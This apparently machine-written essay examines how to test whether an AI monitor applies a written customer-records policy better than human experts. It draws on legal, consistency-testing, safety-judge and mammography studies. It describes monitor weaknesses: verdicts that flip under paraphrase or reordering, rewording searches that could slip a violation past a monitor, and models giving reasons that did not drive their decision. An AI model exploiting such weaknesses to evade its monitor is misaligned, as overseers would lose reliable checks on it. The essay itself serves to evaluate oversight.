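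It is unclear how much better the judges did under the rule. According to a summary of Klerman and Spamann's published article, about 77% followed the law in Wyoming and less than half did in South Dakota. If the judges were evenly divided between the two courts, an overall rate of 52% implies only about 27% in South Dakota. A gap that large should be statistically significant even with 61 judges, but according to the French account of *Silicon Formalism*, it was not. If the 77% is right, about a quarter of the Wyoming judges did not follow a clear rule, and this figure is the most relevant to a claim about applying clear policies.

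The conditions were probably not equal either. The judges had fifty minutes, which is generous for an experiment, but in court a judge can take longer and ask a clerk to research the doctrine. A time limit hardly constrains a model that can read the whole file in seconds. The comparison still has some use because reviewers also work under time pressure, but it doesn't show whether the judges misunderstood the law or ran short of time.

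GPT-5 may also have seen the answers in its training data, through the paper or discussions of it, because Klerman and Spamann released a draft in 2021, years before GPT-5 came out. This is probably not the whole explanation, since GPT-4.1 also came out after the draft and scored only 50%. But a company should still write new cases for each test and keep them private. It should also write many of them, because GPT-5's 100% comes from eight versions of a single legal problem, and more runs on those versions can't show how it would do on a different problem.

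### Mistakes or good judgment?

Whether GPT-5 did better than the judges depends on what the judges were doing when they departed from the law. Under the Wyoming rule, the choice of law depended only on where the accident happened, so a judge who chose the other state's law applied the rule wrongly, whatever the motive. In their 2021 draft, Klerman and Spamann found that many judges awarded full compensation even when the law seemed to require a cap. The judges may have thought the cap unfair, but its fairness is irrelevant under the Wyoming rule.

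Posner and Saran had defended such departures before. Their paper *Judge AI* (2025) used GPT-4o to repeat an experiment from Spamann and Kloehn's *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought* (2016). In the original experiment, 31 federal judges had 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a war-crimes case. The experiment varied whether the lower court's decision fitted a weak precedent and whether the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically, which was legally irrelevant. The precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, whereas the judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students had responded much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting the model to decide more like a judge, but none worked.

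They concluded that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule when following it would have bad results. Norton (2025), a US bankruptcy judge, quotes the same paper's further argument that because GPT-4o decided like the students, it must be a worse judge than the professionals unless students are better judges than professionals. This argument assumes that professionals' decisions set the standard. That may be reasonable for judging as a whole, but the assumption can't be used to test whether the professionals applied a particular rule correctly, because it presupposes that they did.

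A Washington Post column, excerpted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggested that the judges' fallibility and their wisdom might be the same thing. The two are easier to separate when there is a written policy. An expert who departs from the literal wording to serve the policy's stated purpose, or to make an exception it allows, may be applying it well. But if an expert approves a transfer because the contractor seems like a decent person, that is not applying the policy well, even if the result is harmless. The company may like the decision and want to change the rule, but a monitor that flagged the transfer still applied the existing policy better.

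This defence of the judges is therefore much stronger in South Dakota, where the standard gives them some discretion, than in Wyoming. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran similarly warn against concluding that the judges are less law-abiding than GPT-5. But if the judges had been correcting a defect in the Wyoming rule, we would expect them to do so in the same cases. Spamann and Klerman found that decisions were less predictable than expected even under this seemingly clear rule, which looks more like random error.

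Posner raised other doubts about AI judges in an April 2026 lecture. According to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones*, he said that models can give plausible reasons for a decision that aren't what led to it. He also said that courts are part of a network of institutions that would be hard to reproduce, and that models learn the "official story" of law from published opinions, which may leave out judges' real reasons. When a case could go either way, he wants a human to decide, "so we can argue about it."

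Only some of this counts against a monitor's ability to apply the policy faithfully. Learning the official story is much less of a handicap when the monitor is judged against the written policy. A more serious worry is that a monitor might reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, such as flagging the April file because its name looks suspicious. The twin case with a valid approval helps detect this, since a monitor that reacted to the name would flag both cases.

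### Consistent and rigid

In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) studied the tension between rules and fairness on a much larger scale. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The cases were short descriptions in which following the rule could conflict with doing justice.

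People balanced law and justice. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to do justice. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents made little difference. The models became somewhat less rigid when Katz and Zamir asked them to consider sympathy for the parties or to predict what a judge would decide, but they remained far more rigid than people. Their decisions also varied much less than people's did.

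Lower variation is an advantage when the policy has a clear answer. When it doesn't, experts may vary because they disagree about something real, and a monitor that always gives the same verdict hides that disagreement. The instructions also had a strong effect, so a company that tells its monitor to "enforce the policy strictly" might get very different verdicts from one that tells its monitor to "protect customers", even if both use the same rule. These three models date from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the effect may differ in current monitors.

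### When the letter and the purpose conflict

A rule's purpose is part of what a monitor has to apply, whereas fairness to the parties is often a consideration from outside the rule. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) tested whether models take purpose into account. One of their rules bans dogs from a restaurant to stop noisy pets from disturbing customers. A noisy dog violates both the text and the purpose, and a guest with no animal violates neither. A well-behaved guide dog violates only the text, and a squawking parrot violates only the purpose.

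The same design works for the customer-records rule:

| | Purpose defeated | Purpose respected |
|---|---|---|
| Text violated | The agent emails a customer list to a stranger without approval | A senior manager checks a customer's order history and has the agent send it to that customer, who asked for it, without the data-protection office's approval |
| Text not violated | The agent sends an outside consultant a password to the customer database, but no records | The agent looks up an order number for a colleague in billing |

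The top-left and bottom-right cases have clear answers, so they can go into a test with an answer key. The other two have clear answers only if the policy specifies whether its wording or its purpose takes priority.

In their first experiment, Nunes and colleagues gave 115 people and four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2) 16 cases each, covering four rules. They asked how far each agreed that the person in the case had broken the rule. Some participants saw published cases, and others saw new ones that the researchers wrote after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers.

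Text and purpose both influenced people and all four models. People gave the text slightly less weight on the new cases than on the published ones. Nunes and colleagues hadn't expected this, but every model shifted in the same direction, which is good evidence that the models were doing more than repeating published results. The study doesn't show that they were right about the guide dog, because it measured how closely their judgments matched people's and had no answer key for such cases. The models' ratings also varied less than people's, as in Katz and Zamir's study. The standard deviation of ratings for the same case was 1.16 among people but about 0.6 for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus.

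These results don't necessarily conflict with Katz and Zamir's. A model can ignore sympathy for a litigant and still recognise that a guide dog doesn't cause the problem a rule was meant to prevent. That combination may be desirable in a monitor.

Nunes and colleagues ran four more experiments, which brought the total to 13 models. Changing the system prompt or the rating scale had little effect on how models weighed text and purpose. Longer reasoning also made little difference for most models, but Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-oss, the model family behind OpenAI's policy-reading monitor, gave more weight to purpose when they reasoned for longer. A company that shortens its monitor's reasoning to save money might therefore also change how the monitor decides conflicts between a rule's text and its purpose.

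### Clear rules, but 500 pages of them

A model that can apply one clear rule perfectly may still struggle with a long rulebook. *Bye-bye, Bluebook* (Dahl and Martínez, 2026) tested this with the *Bluebook*, the standard American guide to legal citation. Its rules fill more than 500 pages and leave little to judgment. One rule requires an italic comma before "e.g." when it follows another signal, and an ordinary comma after it.

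In 914 tasks, Dahl and Martínez gave six models all the facts about a source and asked for its citation. They took the correct answers from textbook exercises and *Harvard Law Review* footnotes, which they checked against the rules and corrected in a few places. Experts produced these answers, but anyone with the *Bluebook* and enough time can verify them.

Even the best of these recent models, Claude Opus 5, got only 51.3% of citations entirely right, and the worst, DeepSeek V4 Flash, got 22.7%. The main test ran the models without extended reasoning, but GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results with it. In a separate experiment with five leading law reviews, a reasoning model scored far below the average student in the competitions that select the reviews' editors.

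These scores come from models working from memory, whereas a monitor is given the policy. Giving the models the rules is a closer comparison, and it raised accuracy to only 63.1%. The grading was strict, since a single comma in the wrong typeface made the whole citation wrong. A model that gets each of ten choices in a citation right 95% of the time will produce a perfect citation only about 60% of the time. A monitor that only has to judge whether a finished citation complies has an easier task, though it could also miss an error as small as a comma in the wrong typeface.

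The result still matters for constructed cases. A monitor could beat the experts on a test with one clause and one short log, but do worse than them when given the full policy, with its definitions and exceptions. The test should therefore use the full policy and include cases whose right answers depend on its obscure clauses.

Dahl and Martínez got the best result, 85.5%, by having a model extract the elements of the citation, such as the court and the year, and an ordinary program apply the formatting rules. A company could similarly have a model identify the file, the recipient and any approval, and let a program apply the rule. The same program could generate thousands of constructed cases with their answers. But someone first has to define "outside the company" precisely enough for a program to use, so the program can't help with the newly bought subsidiary.

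### The clauses that need experts

Test writers can still use clear-cut cases to test vague clauses. For a "reasonable care" clause, they could include one case where records are posted publicly, which is a clear violation, and another where they are encrypted and sent to an approved recipient, which is clearly allowed. Wrong answers on these cases show that a monitor can't apply the clause properly. Even a monitor that answers both correctly may decide less clear cases in ways the company would reject.

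Asking ordinary readers what a word means is another way to avoid relying on experts. Posner's lecture mentions a US appeals judge who consulted an AI model about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. A survey could answer that question too. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), drawing on a study by Choi, reports that three models from 2025 missed the average human response by 20 to 24 percentage points, while the typical person missed it by 21 to 23. But a survey only replaces the experts' opinion with the public's, which is a poor guide to a company's policy if the company uses a word like "approval" in its own way.

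Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law* describes Katz's proposal to judge AI decisions on accuracy, consistency, bias, sensitivity and persuasiveness when a legal question has no demonstrably correct answer. Most of these can be measured without an answer key, but those measures don't show whether a decision is correct. A monitor could treat every contractor alike and explain its verdicts persuasively while misunderstanding what the company meant by "outside".

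Companies keep experts largely for these contested cases. If a monitor outperforms the experts on a large and varied set of constructed cases, the company has a good reason to let the monitor decide clear cases, which make up most of an ordinary log. The company has no comparable reason to let it decide contested cases like the one about the subsidiary. The company would also need to know that the monitor can tell clear cases from contested ones, so the test should include unsettled cases, with "the policy does not settle this" as the correct answer.

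## What can consistency and invariance tests establish?

Unlike a constructed case, a consistency test doesn't require the test writer to know the right verdict, only how the right verdicts on related cases must compare. A company may be unsure whether its agent is allowed to send anonymised records to a contractor, but still know that the answer doesn't depend on the contractor's first name. If the policy settles the case, a reviewer who allows the transfer to Peter but flags an identical transfer to Paul has made a mistake.

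Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general method for testing models whose answers people can't verify. They look for inputs that stand in a relation *P*, chosen so that the true answers must then stand in a relation *Q*. A model *f* is consistent if, for all inputs,

*P*(*x₁*, *x₂*, …) ⟹ *Q*(*f*(*x₁*), *f*(*x₂*), …).

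For the two transfers, *P* is "the logs differ only in the recipient's first name" and *Q* is "the verdicts are the same". If a model's answers break *Q*, at least one of them is wrong, but the test doesn't show which. This is an invariance test, in which an irrelevant change must leave the answer unchanged. Other relations require the answers to follow an order. For example, a forecast of the men's 100-metre world record can't be slower for 2040 than for 2028. Software testers call checking such relations between answers metamorphic testing.

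### Blunders by a superhuman chess engine

Chess engines are so much stronger than people that nobody can reliably check their evaluation of a single difficult position. But even a beginner can see that rotating the board doesn't change either side's chances if there are no pawns and castling is no longer possible. Fluri and colleagues used rules like this to test Leela Chess Zero, an engine that rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win).

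| Change that should not affect the rating | Positions | Ratings differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the move the engine recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping White's and Black's positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

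Most of the differences were small, but a few were very large. In one position from a master-level game, the engine gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move. After that move, it put Black's chance at zero. Letting the engine search eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures only three- to sevenfold.

Random sampling is a slow way to find such blunders. Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters positions and keeps those that make the engine most inconsistent. It found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. For example, differences above 0.75 appeared in 0.09% of its positions, compared with 0.01% of random ones.

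Leela plays better than any human despite these failures, so a monitor could fail some consistency tests and still apply a policy better than the experts. Its failures count against it in the comparison only if the experts fail less often on the same tests.

The paper's legal experiments used language models that are now obsolete, so their failure rates are only of historical interest. One model, based on BERT, predicted whether each of 500 cases from the European Court of Human Rights contained a violation. When GPT-3.5-turbo paraphrased a randomly chosen fact in each case, the prediction changed only where the model had put the probability of a violation close to 50%. Paraphrasing the fact the model weighted most heavily reversed half of its "no violation" predictions, but only 7% of its "violation" predictions.

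In the other legal experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether 1,560 suspects should get bail. Fluri and colleagues gave each suspect ten altered criminal records, some clearly better than the real one and some clearly worse. For 78 suspects (5%), the model denied bail on the real record but granted it on a worse one.

A monitor trained to pass one consistency test may do no better on others. For example, learning to ignore names may not help it ignore word order. In a further experiment on forecasting, GPT-4's probabilities for an event and for its opposite were badly inconsistent on 10.9% of questions. A prompt that told the model to consider both questions together reduced this to 2.9%, but serious inconsistencies between paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

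### Five tests for the customer-records rule

The company could use the following tests on its own policy. The first three are invariance tests.

| Test | What changes | What the verdict must do |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The policy says the agent "is prohibited from sending" records instead of "must not send" them | Stay the same |
| Irrelevant names | The contractor is called Paul instead of Peter | Stay the same |
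| Order of presentation | The exceptions come before the rule instead of after it | Stay the same |
| Worse violation | The agent sends the same file without approval, plus the customers' payment details | Never go from "violation" to "allowed" |
| Changed clause | The policy accepts a sales manager's approval instead of the data-protection office's | Change wherever only a sales manager approved |

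Each pair needs care, because a change that looks irrelevant may not be. Swapping two entries in a log matters if one is the approval and the other is the transfer. Replacing "customer records" with "customer data" may widen the rule. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), researchers generated many such tests automatically. They checked 967 apparent violations by hand and found that 62% were real faults. Tests with labelled answers found more faults overall, but the metamorphic tests caught some that the labelled ones missed.

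Several people should therefore check each pair before anyone sees the verdicts. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) accepted a reworded policy as equivalent only if three annotators agreed that it kept six features of the original, including its scope, exceptions and risk tolerance.

The names test checks for irrelevant influences like the sympathy that swayed some human judges. The worse-violation test applies the bail experiment to customer records. The worse case should contain everything in the milder one plus something else the policy forbids, so that nobody has to weigh one kind of harm against another.

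### Why the verdict must sometimes change

A monitor that answers "allowed" to everything passes the first four tests. It never changes its verdict, so no irrelevant change can affect it, and it never judges a worse violation more leniently than a milder one. It fails only the changed-clause test, where at least one of two identical verdicts must be wrong.

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) define a judge's invariance, *S*, as the share of harmless edits that leave its verdict unchanged, and its sensitivity, *R*, as the share of meaningful edits that change it. A judge that always gives the same verdict has *S* = 1 and *R* = 0. They prove that neither number limits the other, so even perfect invariance doesn't show whether a judge notices meaningful edits.

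They then measured both for seven language models that judged whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict. Each model's threshold was set so that at least 90% of harmless edits left its verdict unchanged. At those thresholds, *S* was 0.945 but *R* was only 0.319, meaning the models missed about two-thirds of the edits that should have changed the verdict. They detected edits that made a claim cover more situations better than edits that made it more certain. A monitor with the same weakness might detect an extra recipient but miss that "probably approved" has become "approved".

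The changed-clause test can also expose one kind of shared error. Reviewers who still follow the old handbook would answer "allowed" under both versions of the clause. The three invariance tests would not reveal this error, because these reviewers make the same mistake with both Peter and Paul.

### Current monitors and judges

Weng and colleagues tested both halves on models that read an AI agent's log and a safety policy, then call the agent's behaviour safe or unsafe. They used four small, cheap models of the kind companies often use as monitors, and one frontier model, GPT-5.6-sol. A model can change its verdict on an identical prompt, so they ran each original prompt three times and subtracted this background rate of change.

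| Model | Verdicts that change on a rerun | Extra changes when an equivalent policy is used | Changes when a lenient policy replaces a strict one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | None | 59.0% |

The models' verdicts clearly depended on what the policy said. When a lenient version replaced a strict one, 515 of the 516 verdicts that changed went from "unsafe" to "safe". But the small models' verdicts also depended on how the policy was written. Moving the exceptions to the front changed an extra 9.1% of DeepSeek's verdicts. In one case, the agent had correctly refused an illegal request, but the verdict changed with the position of an irrelevant exception.

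Weng and colleagues conclude that the models can't distinguish real changes to a policy from cosmetic ones. That conclusion is too strong, since the real change affected at least three times as many verdicts as any rewording did. They also rate GPT-5.6-sol as "fragile", because 31% of its changed verdicts were on clear cases where the policy had been reworded but its meaning hadn't changed. But rewording changed its verdicts no more often than a rerun did, so the cause is probably randomness. A majority vote over several runs might remove much of it.

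The ranking of the models also depended on the policy. Of the small models, GPT-5.4-mini was the least affected by rewordings of the main policy, but the most affected when Weng and colleagues repeated the test with another policy. A company therefore can't rely on published results and has to test a monitor on its own rules.

A low average rate of changed verdicts can hide failures on the cases that matter most. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested six small safety classifiers by paraphrasing the text they were checking. Fewer than 1% of verdicts changed among texts that a classifier had confidently called safe, but 36% to 75% changed among those it had confidently called unsafe. If 2% of the actions in a log are violations, and verdicts change on half of these but on 0.5% of permitted actions, the overall rate is only about 1.5%. The company should report the rates for flagged and permitted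 actions separately.

### From violated pairs to an error rate

A consistency test also gives a minimum for how often a reviewer is wrong. Suppose the company makes 500 pairs of cases, using no case twice. The monitor violates the required relation in 30 pairs (6%) and the experts in 90 (18%). Each of these pairs contains at least one wrong verdict, so the monitor made at least 30 mistakes in 1,000 verdicts and the experts made at least 90.

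In general, if a share *v* of *n* separate pairs is violated, there are at least *vn* mistakes among 2*n* verdicts. The error rate on those cases is therefore at least

*vn* / 2*n* = *v*/2.

This gives floors of 3% for the monitor and 9% for the experts.

The pairs must be separate because otherwise one mistake can count several times. If the company compared one log with ten variants, a single wrong verdict on the original could make all ten comparisons fail. In the bail experiment, each suspect had eleven records, and the model was inconsistent on 78 suspects. This proves only that it made at least 78 mistakes in 17,160 decisions, or about 0.5%.

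The floor also falls if some of the pairs are faulty. If only 62% of the experts' violations were real, as in the metamorphic testing study, their floor would be 5.6% instead of 9%.

### Why two floors cannot rank two reviewers

The experts' floor is three times as high as the monitor's, but the monitor could still be wrong more often. In an invariance test with yes/no verdicts, a violated pair contains exactly one mistake. A pair that passes contains either none or two. If *w* is the share of all pairs in which both verdicts are wrong, the error rate is

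*v*/2 + *w*.

The test measures *v* but not *w*. Suppose the monitor always misapplies a clause that decides 15% of the pairs, while the experts never make the same mistake on both cases in a pair. The monitor is then wrong 3% + 15% = 18% of the time, twice the experts' 9%, even though it is inconsistent a third as often.

If all mistakes were independent slips, the ranking would be reliable. A reviewer who errs with probability *e* on each case would produce violations in a share 2*e*(1 − *e*) of the pairs. If reviewers are right more often than not, a violation rate of 18% would mean that the experts err 10% of the time, and a rate of 6% that the monitor errs about 3.1% of the time. But independence is least plausible for monitors, which can repeat the same mistakes very consistently, as the model in Im's study did.

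Fischman's *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* gives an extreme example. Two judges who decide every case wrongly in the same way are perfectly consistent. If the court appoints a third judge who is always right, its decisions become less consistent but more accurate.

The formula suggests a way to complete the comparison. The experts' error rate is at least 9%, however many mistakes they repeat, so the company only needs to check the monitor's verdicts, using a random sample of the pairs on which it was consistent. If both of the monitor's verdicts are wrong in fewer than 6% of all pairs, its error rate is below 9% and it has beaten the experts. The margin should allow for chance, since with 500 pairs the experts' minimum error rate could easily be anywhere from 7% to 11%. The company also needs trustworthy labels for this check, so it should use pairs whose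 correct verdict follows plainly from the policy's text.

### When the policy leaves a case open

The bound assumes that each case has one right verdict. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) points out that some items or criteria are ambiguous enough to allow several. If the policy doesn't settle whether anonymised records are "customer records", a reviewer who allows the transfer to Peter and flags the one to Paul has treated like cases differently, which is unfair to someone, but neither verdict misapplies the policy.

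Fischman works out how this affects what we can infer from disagreement. Suppose two judges receive cases at random, and one grants 20% of claims while the other grants 35%. If both heard every case, they would disagree on at least 15% of them. If the law settles every case, their average error rate is at least 7.5%, which is *v*/2 again. If the law leaves 15% of cases open, it is possible that neither judge has made a mistake. We can't tell from their decisions alone which of these is true.

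This method works without showing anyone the same case twice, so a company could apply it to its ordinary review queue if it assigns cases at random. The method gives only a minimum rate of disagreement. Fischman calculates from the overall voting rates of Justices Thomas and Ginsburg of the US Supreme Court that they must have disagreed in at least 33% of cases in the 2000s. They actually disagreed in 41%.

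### Being right every time

Adding an answer key to a consistency test ensures that a consistently wrong model fails. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) does this with 544 simple questions about text and images, arranged in groups of four close variants. In one question, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them.

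The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%, when Kelly and colleagues gave credit only for being right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group. The weakest model's rate of getting a group right at least once was 80 points higher than its rate of getting a group right consistently.

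Part of this fall comes from requiring all four answers in a group to be correct. A person who is right 97% of the time, with independent slips, would meet that requirement only 88.5% of the time. The questions were also unusually hard for models, since each group started from a question that at least one model had got wrong during development. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a monitor that reads only text might do better, while the result is more concerning for one that checks screenshots. According to Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, models improved significantly on the exam in the six months before its release.

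The equivalent test for a monitor would use groups of constructed cases and give credit for a group only if the monitor judges every case in it correctly. Experts would need to take the same test with the same scoring, because all-or-nothing scoring makes any fallible reviewer look worse than case-by-case scoring would.

### How consistent are human experts?

Organisations usually overestimate how consistent their experts are. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, proposed measuring consistency with a noise audit, in which people who do the same job independently judge the same realistic cases. Kahneman explains in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'* that nobody has to know the right answers, because the audit measures only how much the judgments vary.

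strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* reports that 828 senior executives, asked how much experts' judgments would vary, gave a median answer of 10%. In an audit of an insurance company, the median difference between underwriters' prices for identical policies was 55%. Claims adjusters' payouts for identical claims differed by 43%.

For numerical judgments, Kahneman gives the relation

mean squared error = bias² + noise².

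Bias is the average error, which corresponds to shared error, and noise is the variation around that average. A noise audit measures only noise. An underwriting model with no noise would still be less accurate than the human underwriters if its bias were larger than their bias and noise combined.

The book *Noise* divides noise in judgment into three kinds. Some judges are harsher than others overall (level noise), the same judge varies from day to day (occasion noise), and judges differ over which cases are serious (pattern noise). Pattern noise is often the largest. In one study of criminal sentencing, the average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years on average.

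Testing one expert twice detects only day-to-day variation, but even that can be large. Collins, discussing an article on noise that Kahneman co-wrote, cites a correlation of 0.63 between pathologists' two ratings of the same biopsies. When software developers estimated the same project twice, their two estimates differed by a median of 71%.

The most informative study of repeated decisions is a forensic one, because its researchers knew the right answers. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues gave each of 72 examiners 25 pairs of prints that the examiner had compared about seven months earlier, without telling them so. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their match decisions and 90.1% of their non-match decisions. Most of the changed decisions became "inconclusive" rather than the opposite verdict.

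When examiners had wrongly ruled out a match, they made the same mistake again 30% of the time. A repeat test without an answer key would have missed all of those repeated errors. None of the four false matches recurred, but four cases are too few to support a conclusion.

Written criteria do not always make graders consistent. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites a study in which 28 graders of computing work shared a rubric but showed almost no agreement, and were inconsistent even when they regraded work they had already marked. *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks* (2024) reports a more encouraging result. An instructor who rescored the same answers after about ten weeks had an agreement score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect. The student assistants were less consistent with themselves.

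Decision-makers also often disagree when the stakes are high. *Judicial Errors* estimates that judges would disagree on at least 17% of Canadian refugee appeals, although they approve only 14% on average.

Fingerprint examiners changed about one decision in ten, and the models Weng and colleagues tested changed between 0.7% and 6.8% of their verdicts on a rerun. These figures don't show that the models would apply a policy more consistently, because the examiners had deliberately difficult prints, three possible answers, and seven months between decisions. Comparing the company's experts with its monitor would require giving both the same pairs.

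### Giving experts and monitors the same test

Memory is the biggest obstacle to a fair comparison. An expert who recognises the second version of a case may repeat the first verdict to avoid contradicting it, and so look more consistent than usual. A monitor can also copy its earlier answer if it sees both versions in one session, but not if it judges each version in a new session.

Long gaps, unrelated cases in between and small changes to irrelevant details make people less likely to recognize a repeated case. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes a study in which annotators rated the same pairs of texts again after a long delay and in reverse order. Their ratings changed by 0.21 to 0.33 points on average on a five-point scale, so people can be fairly consistent on some tasks even when recognition is less likely.

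But a long gap gives experts time to learn. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), experts labelled techniques of social influence before and after a large annotation project. Their agreement with their own earlier labels was 0.514 on Krippendorff's alpha, higher than their agreement with each other (0.383 before and 0.405 after). Some of the changed labels may have been improvements, and the study notes that perfect self-agreement would have ruled out any gain in competence. The *v*/2 bound still correctly counts one mistake in each violated pair, but the expert may no longer make that mistake.

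The company can avoid both problems by showing each expert only one version of a case, chosen at random. If experts flag 12% of the transfers to Peter and 18% of the otherwise identical transfers to Paul, and the difference is too large to be luck, the name affected their verdicts. This method can't identify which experts were inconsistent, and it misses changes in verdicts that cancel out. It also needs many more verdicts than a test in which each expert judges both versions.

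If different experts judge the two cases in a pair, the violation rate includes differences in how strictly they judge and how they interpret the policy. That rate is the right one for a company that wants to know how much a verdict depends on who is on duty. But the same expert should judge both cases if the claim is that the monitor is more consistent than a typical expert.

Finally, the company should choose the pairs before it sees anyone's verdicts. Engineers can try thousands of rewordings on a monitor until one changes its verdict, but they can't do this to a compliance officer. This kind of search is useful for security, since someone who wants to steal customer records may try the same thing. But if the company compared these failures with the experts' failures on ordinary pairs, the monitor would look worse only because the company had searched harder for its mistakes.

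## Can later outcomes show who applied the policy better?

Outcome validation means judging decisions by later events that did not depend on the experts' opinion. Suppose an expert allows the agent to send a customer file to a new contractor, but the monitor would have blocked the transfer. If the contractor's staff are selling the customers' addresses three months later, this counts in the monitor's favour, whatever the company's experts think of the transfer.

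Later outcomes can show who applied the policy better only if two conditions are met. First, the company must observe the outcome whatever the reviewer decided, because otherwise it sees the results of only some decisions. Second, the outcome must be one that the policy exists to bring about or prevent. If the rule on customer records exists to protect customers' data, leaks are a relevant outcome and sales revenue is not.

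### Cancers that appear later

Breast cancer screening comes close to meeting both conditions. Radiologists read mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide which women to recall for further tests. If they miss a cancer, it may be diagnosed before the next screening, often because the woman notices symptoms. Doctors call this an interval cancer. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* calls the frequency of interval cancers a central measure of how well screening works.

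Researchers can use interval cancers to test the radiologists without relying on a radiologist's opinion of the original image. The tumour grows regardless of what the first reader wrote, and a tissue sample can confirm it. A single interval cancer doesn't prove a mistake, since the tumour may have been invisible at screening. But if researchers assign women to two screening methods at random, invisible tumours should be about equally common in both groups, so a large difference in interval cancers must come from the screening.

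*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that did this with about 106,000 Swedish women. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The score determined whether one or two radiologists read the mammogram. The researchers then followed the women for two years.

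| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who were correctly passed | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in detection was statistically significant, but the 12% reduction in interval cancers was not. The true effect could be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. That range was narrow enough to meet the trial's main aim of showing that AI support didn't raise the rate by more than 20%. To have a four-in-five chance of confirming a 12% reduction, the researchers would have needed about 590,000 women in each group, 11 times as many as they had.

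The detection rates are weaker evidence than they look. They imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76, yet the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been noticed within two years. Some would have become dangerous later, and finding those early is the purpose of screening. Others might never have harmed anyone. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89), which is encouraging, though the trial reports this difference only descriptively.

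Radiologists in the trial worked with the AI's scores and marks, so the trial also doesn't test the AI alone. It shows that radiologists with AI did at least about as well as pairs of radiologists without it. If a company's experts could see the monitor's flags during a similar trial, the company couldn't credit the monitor alone with the result.

### What follow-up adds to human labels

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI system alone on 115,973 old mammograms from five British screening services. The study counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, long enough to include the next screening.

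| When the cancer came to light | Cancers | Share the AI flagged on the first mammogram |
|---|---|---|
| At the original screening | 876 | 91.3% |
| Between screenings | 336 | 25.0% |
| At the next screening | 789 | 25.1% |
| Total | 2,001 | 54.1% |

The AI did clearly better than the first human reader, who flagged 43.7% of all these cancers. A study that counted only the first row would not have shown this, because a cancer enters that row only if the human readers recalled the woman, so the AI can't beat their joint decision there. With follow-up, the AI also gets credit for flagging cancers that the readers missed.

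Part of the AI's lead came from flagging more women. It would have recalled 6.5%, compared with 5.5% for the first reader. But among women attending for the first time, it recalled far fewer (7.1% compared with 11.8%) and found at least as many cancers, so flagging more women can't explain that result. The AI can also get credit for lucky guesses when it is scored on later outcomes. When it flagged a woman who later had an interval cancer, it had marked the cancer's exact location in only 58.1% of cases.

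A Danish study of 249,402 screenings, *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, found no such lead. At a threshold where the AI raised false alarms as often as the first readers, it flagged 117 interval cancers and they flagged 39. But of the cancers detected at screening, the AI flagged 1,156 and the readers 1,252. In total, the AI flagged 1,273 cancers and the readers 1,291.

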